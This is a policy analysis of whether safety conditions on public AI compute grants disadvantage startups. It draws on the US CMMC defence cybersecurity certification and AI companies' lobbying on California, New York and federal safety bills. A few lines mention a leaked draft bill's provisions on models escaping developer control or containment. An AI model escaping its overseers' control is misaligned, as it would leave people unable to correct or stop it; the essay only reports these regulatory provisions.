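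If 200 equally good startups each apply for the average amount of computing time and the government can supply 30 of them, each has a 15 percent chance of success. If a safety condition makes 60 withdraw, the government can still use all its computing time to support 30 startups, and the chance for each of the remaining 140 rises to 21 percent. If meeting the condition costs $102,000 and only winners have to pay it, each remaining applicant's expected gain rises from about $126,000 to $158,000. The startups that stay are better off with the condition because they face fewer competitors.

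The $594,000 condition is harder to make up for. It leaves a winner with about $244,000, so the remaining applicants would gain on average only if at least 142 of the 200 withdrew.

The result also reverses if applicants must comply before they apply, because all of them then pay but only 15 percent win a grant. To break even, a startup would need a grant of 272,000 GPU-hours with the cheaper condition and almost 1.6 million with the more expensive one, which is more than any British programme offers to a single startup. When few applicants succeed, when they have to pay can therefore matter more than how much. A startup might still go ahead if customers or investors also valued the security.

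UKRI sorts applications to the open access call into three tiers by quality. It gives computing time to the top tier first, then to some of the middle tier until the budget runs out, choosing partly at random where necessary. A strong applicant therefore has much better odds than 15 percent, and more reason to pay for compliance in advance than an applicant whose idea divides the assessors.

A condition can also reduce the number of winners even if the government awards every GPU-hour. The 8 million GPU-hours in the open access call would cover 160 of the smallest grants or five of the largest. If a condition made every grant below 237,600 hours unattractive, the call could support at most 33 projects. The call invited projects "of all scales", but an expensive condition would deter the small ones. At $2.50 an hour, the cheaper condition would not have this effect, because even the smallest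 grant is worth more than the condition costs.

With the larger requests typical of the Sovereign AI fund, a moderate condition would probably change who wins more than how many take part. Startups with little cash and no security staff are the most likely to withdraw, and better-funded applicants would take their places. This does little harm if the replacements are just as promising, but it hurts developer diversity more if the poorer startups are also the ones trying unusual designs.

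Early winners may also get more help later. The Sovereign AI fund obtained a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the startups that received computing time, so they may later receive public investment. With Cosine, it secured an option to join the next funding round. Startups that receive computing time can also apply to have visa costs for foreign researchers repaid. Doubleword, one of the first six to win computing time, later won one of the first two contracts under the government's procurement scheme, worth £2 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards First Sovereign AI Contracts Worth £5.1 Million* (2026). Doubleword may simply have been the best supplier, but a startup that a condition deters from the first grant could miss later support as well as the computing time.

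Safety conditions are also partly meant to change who wins, since a government would rather support a careful developer than a careless one. A condition does this well if it is cheaper for careful developers to meet. If the cost depends mostly on how many lawyers and security staff a company already employs, the condition will favour rich startups whether they are careful or not.

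## What happened when US public contracts required proof of security

The closest precedent for a safety condition on AI support is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which requires companies that want certain Pentagon contracts to show that they protect the information the government shares with them. It is a condition rather than a mandate because companies can avoid it by selling to other customers. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended a requirement for outside assessments, four months before it was due to take effect, for fear that it would drive small firms out of defence work.

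### From self-reporting to outside inspection

Since 2017, contractors that handle "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive material that is not secret but cannot be made public) have had to meet 110 federal security requirements, such as staff training and two-factor login. The case for these requirements is a version of the weak-link argument. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that even a small supplier may hold critical data or connect to a larger company's network.

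For about eight years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance. In 2022 its inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. The inspectors may have chosen firms they already doubted, but if the ten were a random sample, the result would be strong evidence that more than 70 percent of such contractors were breaking the rules. The review is good evidence that self-reporting was unreliable. It is weaker evidence of how easily a spy could have broken in, because missing just one of the 110 requirements counts as a violation.

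Some contractors fell far short of the requirements. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a timeline kept by a company that sells compliance software, reports that government assessors gave LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, a score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy for almost four years without meeting the security terms of its contracts.

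CMMC left the existing security standards in place and added a system for checking that contractors met them, instead of taking their word for it. Companies complained that the first version was complicated and expensive, so the Pentagon simplified it in 2024 and let more of them assess themselves. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the three levels of the simplified version.

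| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company itself or an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. It planned to introduce the checks in four phases. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors at Level 2 to pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract. The assessors would have read company records, interviewed employees and tested some of the security measures. Phase III would have added the Level 3 inspections in November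 2027, and by November 2028 the programme would have covered every relevant contract.

### The suspension and the review

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II and put the later phases on hold. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly, in a memorandum quoted in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026). Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of buying, said the pause would keep companies "who would otherwise be forced out of the market", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Officials told contracting staff to remove requirements for outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026).

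The 110 requirements and the self-assessments still apply, and Davies therefore said that the Pentagon was cutting red tape and not security. That is correct about the legal duty, but the practical effect depends on how many firms meet the requirements without outside checks, and the 2022 review is discouraging. A month after the suspension, Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors' self-assessment scores had reached a record high while the contractors themselves doubted them. The government still does some spot checks, and a false score can lead to a lawsuit like the one LOGZONE settled. Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026).

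The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to review the programme and asked industry for comments. By September it had more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. That does not show that half of all contractors agreed, because people who dislike a rule are more likely to write in and many of the responses did not come from contractors. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of press reports, says that internal Pentagon documents covered 997 responses, of which 509 came from the defence industry.

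The review has not led to a decision to abolish outside inspection. In late October the task force outlined possible short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included more consistent guidance for assessors, clearer labels on sensitive information, and credit for companies that already meet a similar standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. By 30 October the Pentagon had approved none of these options and set no new date.

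### What the security costs and what the proof costs

Public debate about CMMC has confused the cost of securing a company's systems with the cost of proving that they are secure. The Pentagon estimated only the cost of proof, while the Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms, estimated the total. SBA (2026) gives separate figures for firms that need an outside assessment and firms that can assess themselves.

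| Estimate for a small firm at Level 2 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's fee (Pentagon) | about $31,000 | Payment to the outside organisation |
| Outside assessment (Pentagon) | about $102,000 | The fee, plus the firm's own preparation, paperwork and staff time |
| Total with self-assessment (SBA) | up to about $388,600 | All compliance costs |
| Total with outside assessment (SBA) | up to about $593,800 | All compliance costs |

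The Pentagon's cost estimate left out new equipment, security staff and repairs to a deficient network because contractors should have paid for these years earlier. CSIS considers that assumption reasonable, but it makes the estimate much too low for a firm that ignored the rules, and the inspector general's review suggests that such firms were common.

These figures suggest that the suspension removed less than half of the burden. The SBA estimates that a firm saves about $205,000, or 35 percent of the total, by switching from an outside assessment to a self-assessment. If the Pentagon's $102,000 is closer to the true cost of an outside assessment, the saving is at most 17 percent. The rest pays for security that the firm must still have. The industry's comments support this. Respondents often named software licences, specialised systems, documentation and confusion over what they had to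 protect, though some also complained about the assessors' fees.

In *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies*, Thomas Graham of Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, attributes the shock over costs to "delayed compliance". Redspin benefits if companies buy assessments, but the history supports Graham's explanation. Delayed compliance also raises a question of fairness between small firms, because those that had obeyed the rules since 2017 had been bidding against rivals that kept their prices down by not complying. An outside check would have ended that advantage.

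The cost of the check itself does fall hardest on small firms. Graham notes that the official estimate for an outside assessment over three years is $104,670 for a small company and $117,768 for a larger one. This compliance cost is almost entirely fixed, since the small company pays 89 percent as much even though it may sell a tiny fraction as much to the Pentagon. Graham thinks the real difference in cost is much wider, because a large network takes longer to inspect.

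A small supplier may do better to leave if its defence sales are too low to cover the cost of compliance. If it keeps 10 percent of those sales as profit, it needs $350,000 of them a year to cover the assessment, which costs about $35,000 a year over three years. If it also has to pay the rest of the SBA's $593,800 over the same three years, it needs almost $2 million a year. A machine shop that sells the Pentagon $200,000 worth of parts a year would lose money in either case, unless it could raise its prices or its better security helped it win other customers.

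The SBA's total of $593,800 per three-year certificate is a maximum, and few firms can be paying it. If each of the 120,000 small firms that the SBA cites paid that much, the annual cost would be about $24 billion, but officials put the cost to small and medium-sized businesses at more than $7 billion a year. Dividing $7 billion by 120,000 gives an average of about $58,000 a year, or $175,000 per certificate. That is more than the Pentagon's estimate for an assessment but less than a third of the SBA's maximum.

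### Paying before the first contract, and other obstacles

A company that already has Pentagon contracts can recover some of its compliance costs. In Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025), a Pentagon official expected contractors to "pass it on to the government" through higher rates. A newcomer without contracts can't do this. It may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete, and it recovers none of that money if it loses. CSIS says this gives incumbents with compliant networks an advantage. This is the clearest support in the American record for the claim that a security condition can protect incumbents, and requiring proof before a company can compete is as much of an obstacle as the cost.

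Large contractors applied the requirement more widely than the Pentagon intended. They are responsible for sensitive information that they pass on to suppliers, and they often cannot tell in advance which suppliers will receive it. Many therefore demanded Level 2 from small firms whose work involved no sensitive information. In April 2026, the missile business of L3Harris gave suppliers that receive sensitive information until 30 July to prove they were certified, wherever the Pentagon's contract required certification. Lockheed Martin used an incentive instead, letting suppliers with Level 2 skip the company's own risk survey.

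The suspension let large contractors keep requirements they had set for their own reasons. Three days later, the American arm of the Israeli company Elbit told suppliers to keep improving their security and to ask their buyer before cancelling an assessment. So a small firm may still need a certificate to keep its main customer, even though the government no longer asks for one.

Poor labelling of sensitive information added to the problem. The SBA's Office of Advocacy said the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses was uncertainty about which information counts as sensitive. A firm that does not know which files it has to protect may have to secure its whole network when securing a few computers would have been enough. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, wanted the Pentagon to fix such faults without postponing or weakening the requirements.

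There were also too few assessors. In December 2025, GAO counted 92 approved assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors. By the end of March, there were 103 organisations, and 1,074 of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 suppliers, about half a percent, had a Level 2 certificate. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought thousands of assessors were needed to reduce waiting times and fees.

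Davies said that about 100 assessors could not assess more than 100,000 companies by the transition date: "the math just simply doesn't math". This exaggerates the problem, because the 100 are organisations with several assessors each, and not every company needed a certificate by 10 November. Two weeks before the suspension, the Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, had explained that this was only the date from which the requirement could appear in new contracts. But the plan fails even on a more generous calculation. To assess 100,000 companies in the two years to November 2028, each of the 103 organisations would have had to finish about 40 a month. All of them together had issued only 1,074 certificates by March.

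The Pentagon had been relying on waivers to deal with any shortage. GAO warned that frequent waivers would defeat the programme's purpose of verifying that companies were secure. It also found that officials had never worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand.

### Whether small firms left

Nobody has published a count of companies that left defence work because of CMMC. The SBA says that the pressure caused "many firms to leave or consider leaving", but it does not say how many left and how many are still suppliers. Its evidence comes partly from a tour of manufacturers and a telephone line for complaints about red tape. These sources help identify what bothers small firms, but they are a poor measure of how many have left.

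The largest number in circulation is a forecast by industry analysts, whom Graham cites without naming. They expect 15 to 20 percent of defence suppliers, or 33,000 to 44,000 companies, to leave because compliance would cost more than the work is worth. The reasoning is plausible for firms like the machine shop above. But without the analysts' method, readers can't tell whether they assumed compliance would cost $100,000 or $600,000, a difference that would greatly change the forecast.

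Some reports have also overstated official findings. DefenseScoop wrote that, according to GAO, the standards might force some small businesses out of the industry. GAO only listed the possibility that small businesses "may decide not to participate" as one of several risks that the Pentagon had failed to plan for, and it did not estimate how likely that was.

Even a count of the firms that had left by July 2026 would not have settled the matter. Phase II had not begun, although some Pentagon offices had already included outside assessments in their solicitations. Firms that had left by then were mostly reacting to a future requirement or to pressure from their customers. Others may have been waiting to see whether the deadline would change. There is good evidence that small firms found CMMC expensive and confusing, and some probably left. The evidence does not show that many left, or that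 the outside assessment drove them away more than the underlying security work did.

The benefits have not been measured any better. GAO examined the Pentagon's plans but did not examine whether certified companies suffer fewer thefts. Davies argued in September that a certificate records a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but does nothing to keep a factory's machines running during an attack.

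### FedRAMP and civilian contracts

Cloud providers face a similar hurdle when they sell to federal agencies. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) requires a provider to document its security, pass an independent assessment and keep reporting afterwards. Other agencies can then reuse the approval. Under the traditional process, a provider usually also needed an agency to sponsor its application, so a startup with no government customers had to win one before it could get the approval that customers wanted. This resembles the problem of paying for CMMC before the first contract, but money alone could not solve it because a company could meet every technical requirement and still have no sponsor.

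FedRAMP 20x, a reform that began in 2025, lets providers apply without a sponsor and replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks on the running system. Both changes should help new companies. The automated checks also address part of Davies's complaint about certificates, because a provider can repeat them whenever its system changes. The checks suit cloud services better than small manufacturers, whose security depends on old machines and paper drawings as well as software.

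In June 2026 federal officials proposed a lighter approach for other contractors. According to Secureframe, the rule would extend duties to protect sensitive information to nearly every company with a federal contract. Cloud services that hold such information would have to match FedRAMP's middle level of security but would not need its full approval. Companies would assess their own compliance, with no outside check. This would avoid the shortage of assessors and most of the cost of proving compliance, but the Pentagon supervised its contractors the same way before CMMC.

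### What carries over to AI support

The higher cost estimate is probably the better starting point for AI startups. The Pentagon could leave security work out of its $102,000 estimate because contractors were already required to do it. A British startup that accepts public computing time has no comparable duty to protect its model weights, so a new condition would make it pay for both the security and the proof. In the British example above, meeting the condition at the higher price cost more than the smaller grants were worth.

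However, a startup with only one valuable thing to protect would probably spend less than $594,000. Much of the expense of CMMC comes from sensitive information that has spread through email, drawings and old databases, often without a clear label. A government that wants to protect model weights can name them in the condition, and the startup can then keep them on a few machines that only a few people can reach. If the startup uses a public supercomputer, the host already guards the building and the hardware. The saving would shrink if the condition also covered training data, research notes and every adapted copy of the model.

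CMMC was short of assessors mainly because it had to cover a large part of an industry of 200,000 companies. Britain's Sovereign AI fund supports dozens, which a handful of assessors could inspect. But CMMC assessors check networks and records, and few would know how to test whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The American record therefore provides some evidence about the cost of protecting model weights, but almost none about the cost of evaluations.

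AI startups are in a worse position than defence contractors to recover compliance costs. A contractor that keeps winning work can spread those costs over years of sales to the government, but a startup that receives a single grant of computing time has no later government bills to add them to. Large customers could also put pressure on AI suppliers, as they did in defence. If banks or cloud companies began to ask every AI supplier for a certificate designed for publicly supported frontier developers, a startup could not avoid the requirement by declining public support.

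The suspension may also make the next condition harder to introduce. Firms that paid for an assessment early spent money that their slower competitors saved. Davies told them it was "not money that is spent in vain", and the assessment may still help them with customers who want proof of security. But a founder who saw the government withdraw a deadline four months before it took effect has good reason to delay spending on the next one.

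Letting startups assess their own security would save them the assessor's fee, but the fund might learn very little about how secure they are. The ten contractors reviewed in 2022 had been under a contractual duty for years, and their customer could sue them. A young AI company has less experience with security rules and more pressure to release its product, so it is unlikely to report on itself more accurately than they did.

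## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

Since 2024 the leading AI companies have taken positions on a series of state and federal proposals, and most of the companies opposed the strictest ones. Anthropic supported more rules than its rivals did, but those rules mostly didn't apply to small developers. Incumbents that wanted to keep out competitors would ask for expensive rules and make sure that small developers had to follow them.

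### California's two bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused serious harm.

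OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that such rules were a matter for the federal government and could drive talent out of California. Google and Meta also objected, and the venture capital firm a16z campaigned against the bill on behalf of startups. Anthropic asked for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting enforcement before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers made many of these changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

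The moat argument does not explain this well. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have paid for an annual audit more easily than a newcomer could, yet all three opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's changes would have made compliance cheaper for its future competitors as well as for itself. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, which fits the argument better. But endorsing licences in general did not commit OpenAI to anything, while SB 1047 would soon have bound it, so its reaction to the bill is better evidence of what it wanted.

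Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls a "weaker sequel". The law requires large frontier developers to protect whistleblowers, report serious safety incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025).

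The main duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company with less revenue has lighter duties if it trains a model that large. A startup that relied on the largest grant from Britain's Sovereign AI fund would be below the compute threshold, since a training run of that size needs about 69 times the GPU-hours that the grant provides.

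Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one. The bill mostly required Anthropic to continue what it was already doing. A press release from Wiener's office said the bill turned voluntary commitments by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI into law. Earlier that month, lawmakers had also removed a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies considered too burdensome, AINews reported.

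That gives Anthropic a possible commercial motive, since the law stops rivals from saving money by abandoning their own commitments. But those rivals are other large developers. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to processors. A company trying to keep entrants out would have had a reason to oppose that part of the bill.

OpenAI tried to limit what SB 53 would require of it. In August 2025, its head of global affairs asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they had joined a comparable federal or international scheme (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI (2025) publicly warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A critic writing as nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request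 "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the easiest set of rules.

The request would have suited companies that already had such agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. A competitor without an agreement would have had to negotiate one or follow California's rules. This could have given OpenAI an advantage, but mainly over other large companies, because SB 53 exempted small ones from its main duties.

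OpenAI also told Newsom that smaller companies should not face compliance requirements meant for larger ones, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was seeking fewer state requirements at the time, so the argument also served its own interests. A year later, a critic used much the same argument against OpenAI, telling Fortune that extra staff, monitoring technology and review committees could protect established companies from competition.

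### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train and, unlike SB 53, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critics at a16z argued that such laws would burden startups. Anthropic had not yet taken an official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the bill was too broad and could be a risk for smaller companies.

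Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after winning changes that brought it closer to SB 53. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it while asking for a federal law. Their support for the final text is therefore little evidence of whether they would have accepted the original.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, an Illinois law from early 2026, and described all three as transparency laws. They fit the view he says Anthropic held at the time, that strict rules written before the risks were clear might impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. They also put little extra burden on a company that already published its safety procedures.

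The companies disagreed more sharply in Massachusetts, over a state senate proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess whether their models could cause a catastrophe. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with other big technology companies. Three assessments a year would be a heavy fixed cost for a small developer, but this proposal, too, is aimed at large ones.

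### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending is better evidence of a company's priorities than public statements, because the company has to give up money it could use elsewhere. The best-funded industry group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group opposes what it considers excessive regulation, especially by the states. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own campaign groups.

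On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Industry opponents of state regulation began with at least five times as much, though neither figure is a final total.

Meta and OpenAI's president were on the same side as the investors who say they speak for small companies, so the split is not neatly between incumbents and startups. One of those investors, a16z, has also invested in OpenAI, so the investors are not purely on the side of small companies either. If Meta believed that safety laws would protect it from new competitors, it had little reason to pay for campaigns against them.

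The money seems to have bought less than the donors hoped. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, although AI did not seem to decide many races. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, seem to be taking voters' unhappiness about AI seriously.

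### The bill Anthropic circulated in private

In October 2026, Politico reported that it had obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it reflected proposals the company had been making openly since June.

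The draft was weaker than those proposals. In June, Amodei had compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block a model that failed to meet high safety standards. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

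The table compares the draft with what Amodei proposed before and after it.

| | June essay | Draft bill, leaked in October | November plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Testing and audits, plus evaluators working inside the companies |
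| Power to stop a model | The government can block or reverse a release | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court | The government can block risky training |
| State safety laws | Not among the listed proposals | Overrides SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | States can go further in most areas |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's draft set no standards for the evaluators and did not let the Commerce Department set any. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

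The draft also required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on companies' security and ways of dealing with models that escape containment.

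The draft would have been a poor way to keep competitors out. Its audits would have been cheap for startups as well as for Anthropic, and a single federal law would spare small companies from following several state laws. a16z has asked Congress to override state AI laws for that reason. The draft would mainly have protected Anthropic from the government, which had already labelled the company a security risk in a dispute with the Pentagon. Critics can reasonably call this regulatory capture, since a company was trying to write weak rules for itself. But weak rules do not keep competitors out, so evidence of capture does not always show that the rules exclude new developers.

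Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. Cimino also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that did not limit regulation, that the power to stop a model needed protection against abuse, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He promised to revise the section on state laws, a promise that Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

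Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, was not satisfied, because he thinks officials should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court later, since some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He accepts that companies circulate bills to show what they are asking for rather than their ideal law, but he concluded from this one that Anthropic would be roughly content with a compromise he finds unacceptable. Cimino's explanation is plausible for a Republican-controlled Congress, but it does not explain why the draft left out the inspection of evaluators that Amodei had proposed in June.

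### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants federal law to require companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. The law would also limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI, and slow frontier progress generally.

The plan reversed the draft's position on state laws. Amodei now argues that a federal law should be "primarily a floor" and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points, despite having attacked the draft. A company trying to keep competitors out would probably prefer official approval to liability. Amodei wants both, which would expose Anthropic to lawsuits even after its models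 had passed the required tests.

The speed limit's effect on entrants would depend on details that Amodei has not settled. He suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait applied only to the most capable models in existence, it would hold back the leaders and give other developers time to catch up. If it applied whenever a company made a large improvement on its own previous model, it would slow the entrants that improve fastest.

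Anthropic has adopted a milder version on its own. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay puts Anthropic at a disadvantage if competitors do not match it. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei proposes for the law. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the plan to harm the company much. The rise does not show whether they expected it to harm competitors more.

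*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's June proposal to require testing of models above a threshold of computing power. The proposal listed no exemption for companies with low revenue. Such a threshold would spare nearly every startup that now gets public computing time, but the requirement would still apply to one that reached the frontier before it had many customers. For that startup, the proposal could be a larger obstacle than the laws Anthropic supported in 2025.

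### Standards written by the leading companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also been planning an organisation that would set safety standards for the industry. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies had been talking privately before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

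Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies originally wanted federal oversight. They later decided to proceed without it and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

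That leaves out federal supervision, an important part of the model. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve its rules. The AI organisation would have no such supervisor to reject rules that needlessly burdened competitors. The plan is also in tension with Amodei's warning in November, reported by Stanton, that people should not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves.

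The joint organisation is the proposal from this period that best fits the argument that safety conditions protect incumbents, because three incumbents would write the standard together. They could not force a startup to join, but a government looking for a ready-made safety condition might require their certificate from anyone who wanted public computing time.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Amodei says the accord recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

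These commitments place no burden on entrants, because they apply only to six of the world's biggest technology companies. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A later programme could copy those standards into its grant terms, and controls designed for such large companies would be a poor fit for a firm with ten employees.

### Whether the companies act together

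The companies have all said at some point that they would prefer federal standards to a patchwork of state laws. They disagree about how strict those standards should be, whether outsiders should audit the companies, and whether states should be free to do more. Their campaign donations went to opposing sides.

If AI companies backed safety rules to keep out new developers, the richest companies should have had the most reason to support them, yet Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. A simpler explanation is that each company mostly resists rules that would change its own behaviour. Meta had built much of its AI strategy on publishing model weights, which the bill would have made riskier. Anthropic already published safety procedures and supported laws that required them. On this explanation, the companies are still acting in their own interest, but they need not be trying to exclude startups.

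No incumbent in these episodes asked a government to attach safety conditions to support for its competitors. The disputes were about mandates for large developers or promises that the companies would make themselves. OpenAI came closer in March 2025, when it told the White House that the Chinese company DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and recommended restrictions on Chinese-made models. But it wanted to keep a foreign rival out of certain markets, not to make the rival's subsidy depend on passing a safety test. Amodei similarly supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. These policies would weaken competitors but would not affect a British or American startup that applied for public computing time.

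### The companies' reply and the campaigners' view

Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture. The company can cite its support for exemptions as evidence against the charge of capture. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained why it had endorsed SB 53 and included the exemption for smaller companies among the law's merits.

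Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz thinks it sometimes does this and sometimes does not. The leaked draft supports his view that it does not always do so.

A different part of Amodei's November essay gives a better reason to doubt the moat theory. He says many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that competitors often became interested in the practice once job candidates mentioned it. A law requiring every large developer to adopt it would remove this recruiting advantage. If Anthropic only wanted to profit from its reputation for safety, it might do better if such practices stayed voluntary.

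People with no product to sell have asked for rules at least as strict as those the companies support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Encode has campaigned for state safety laws, and Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, wants federal rules that officials can strengthen as the technology changes.

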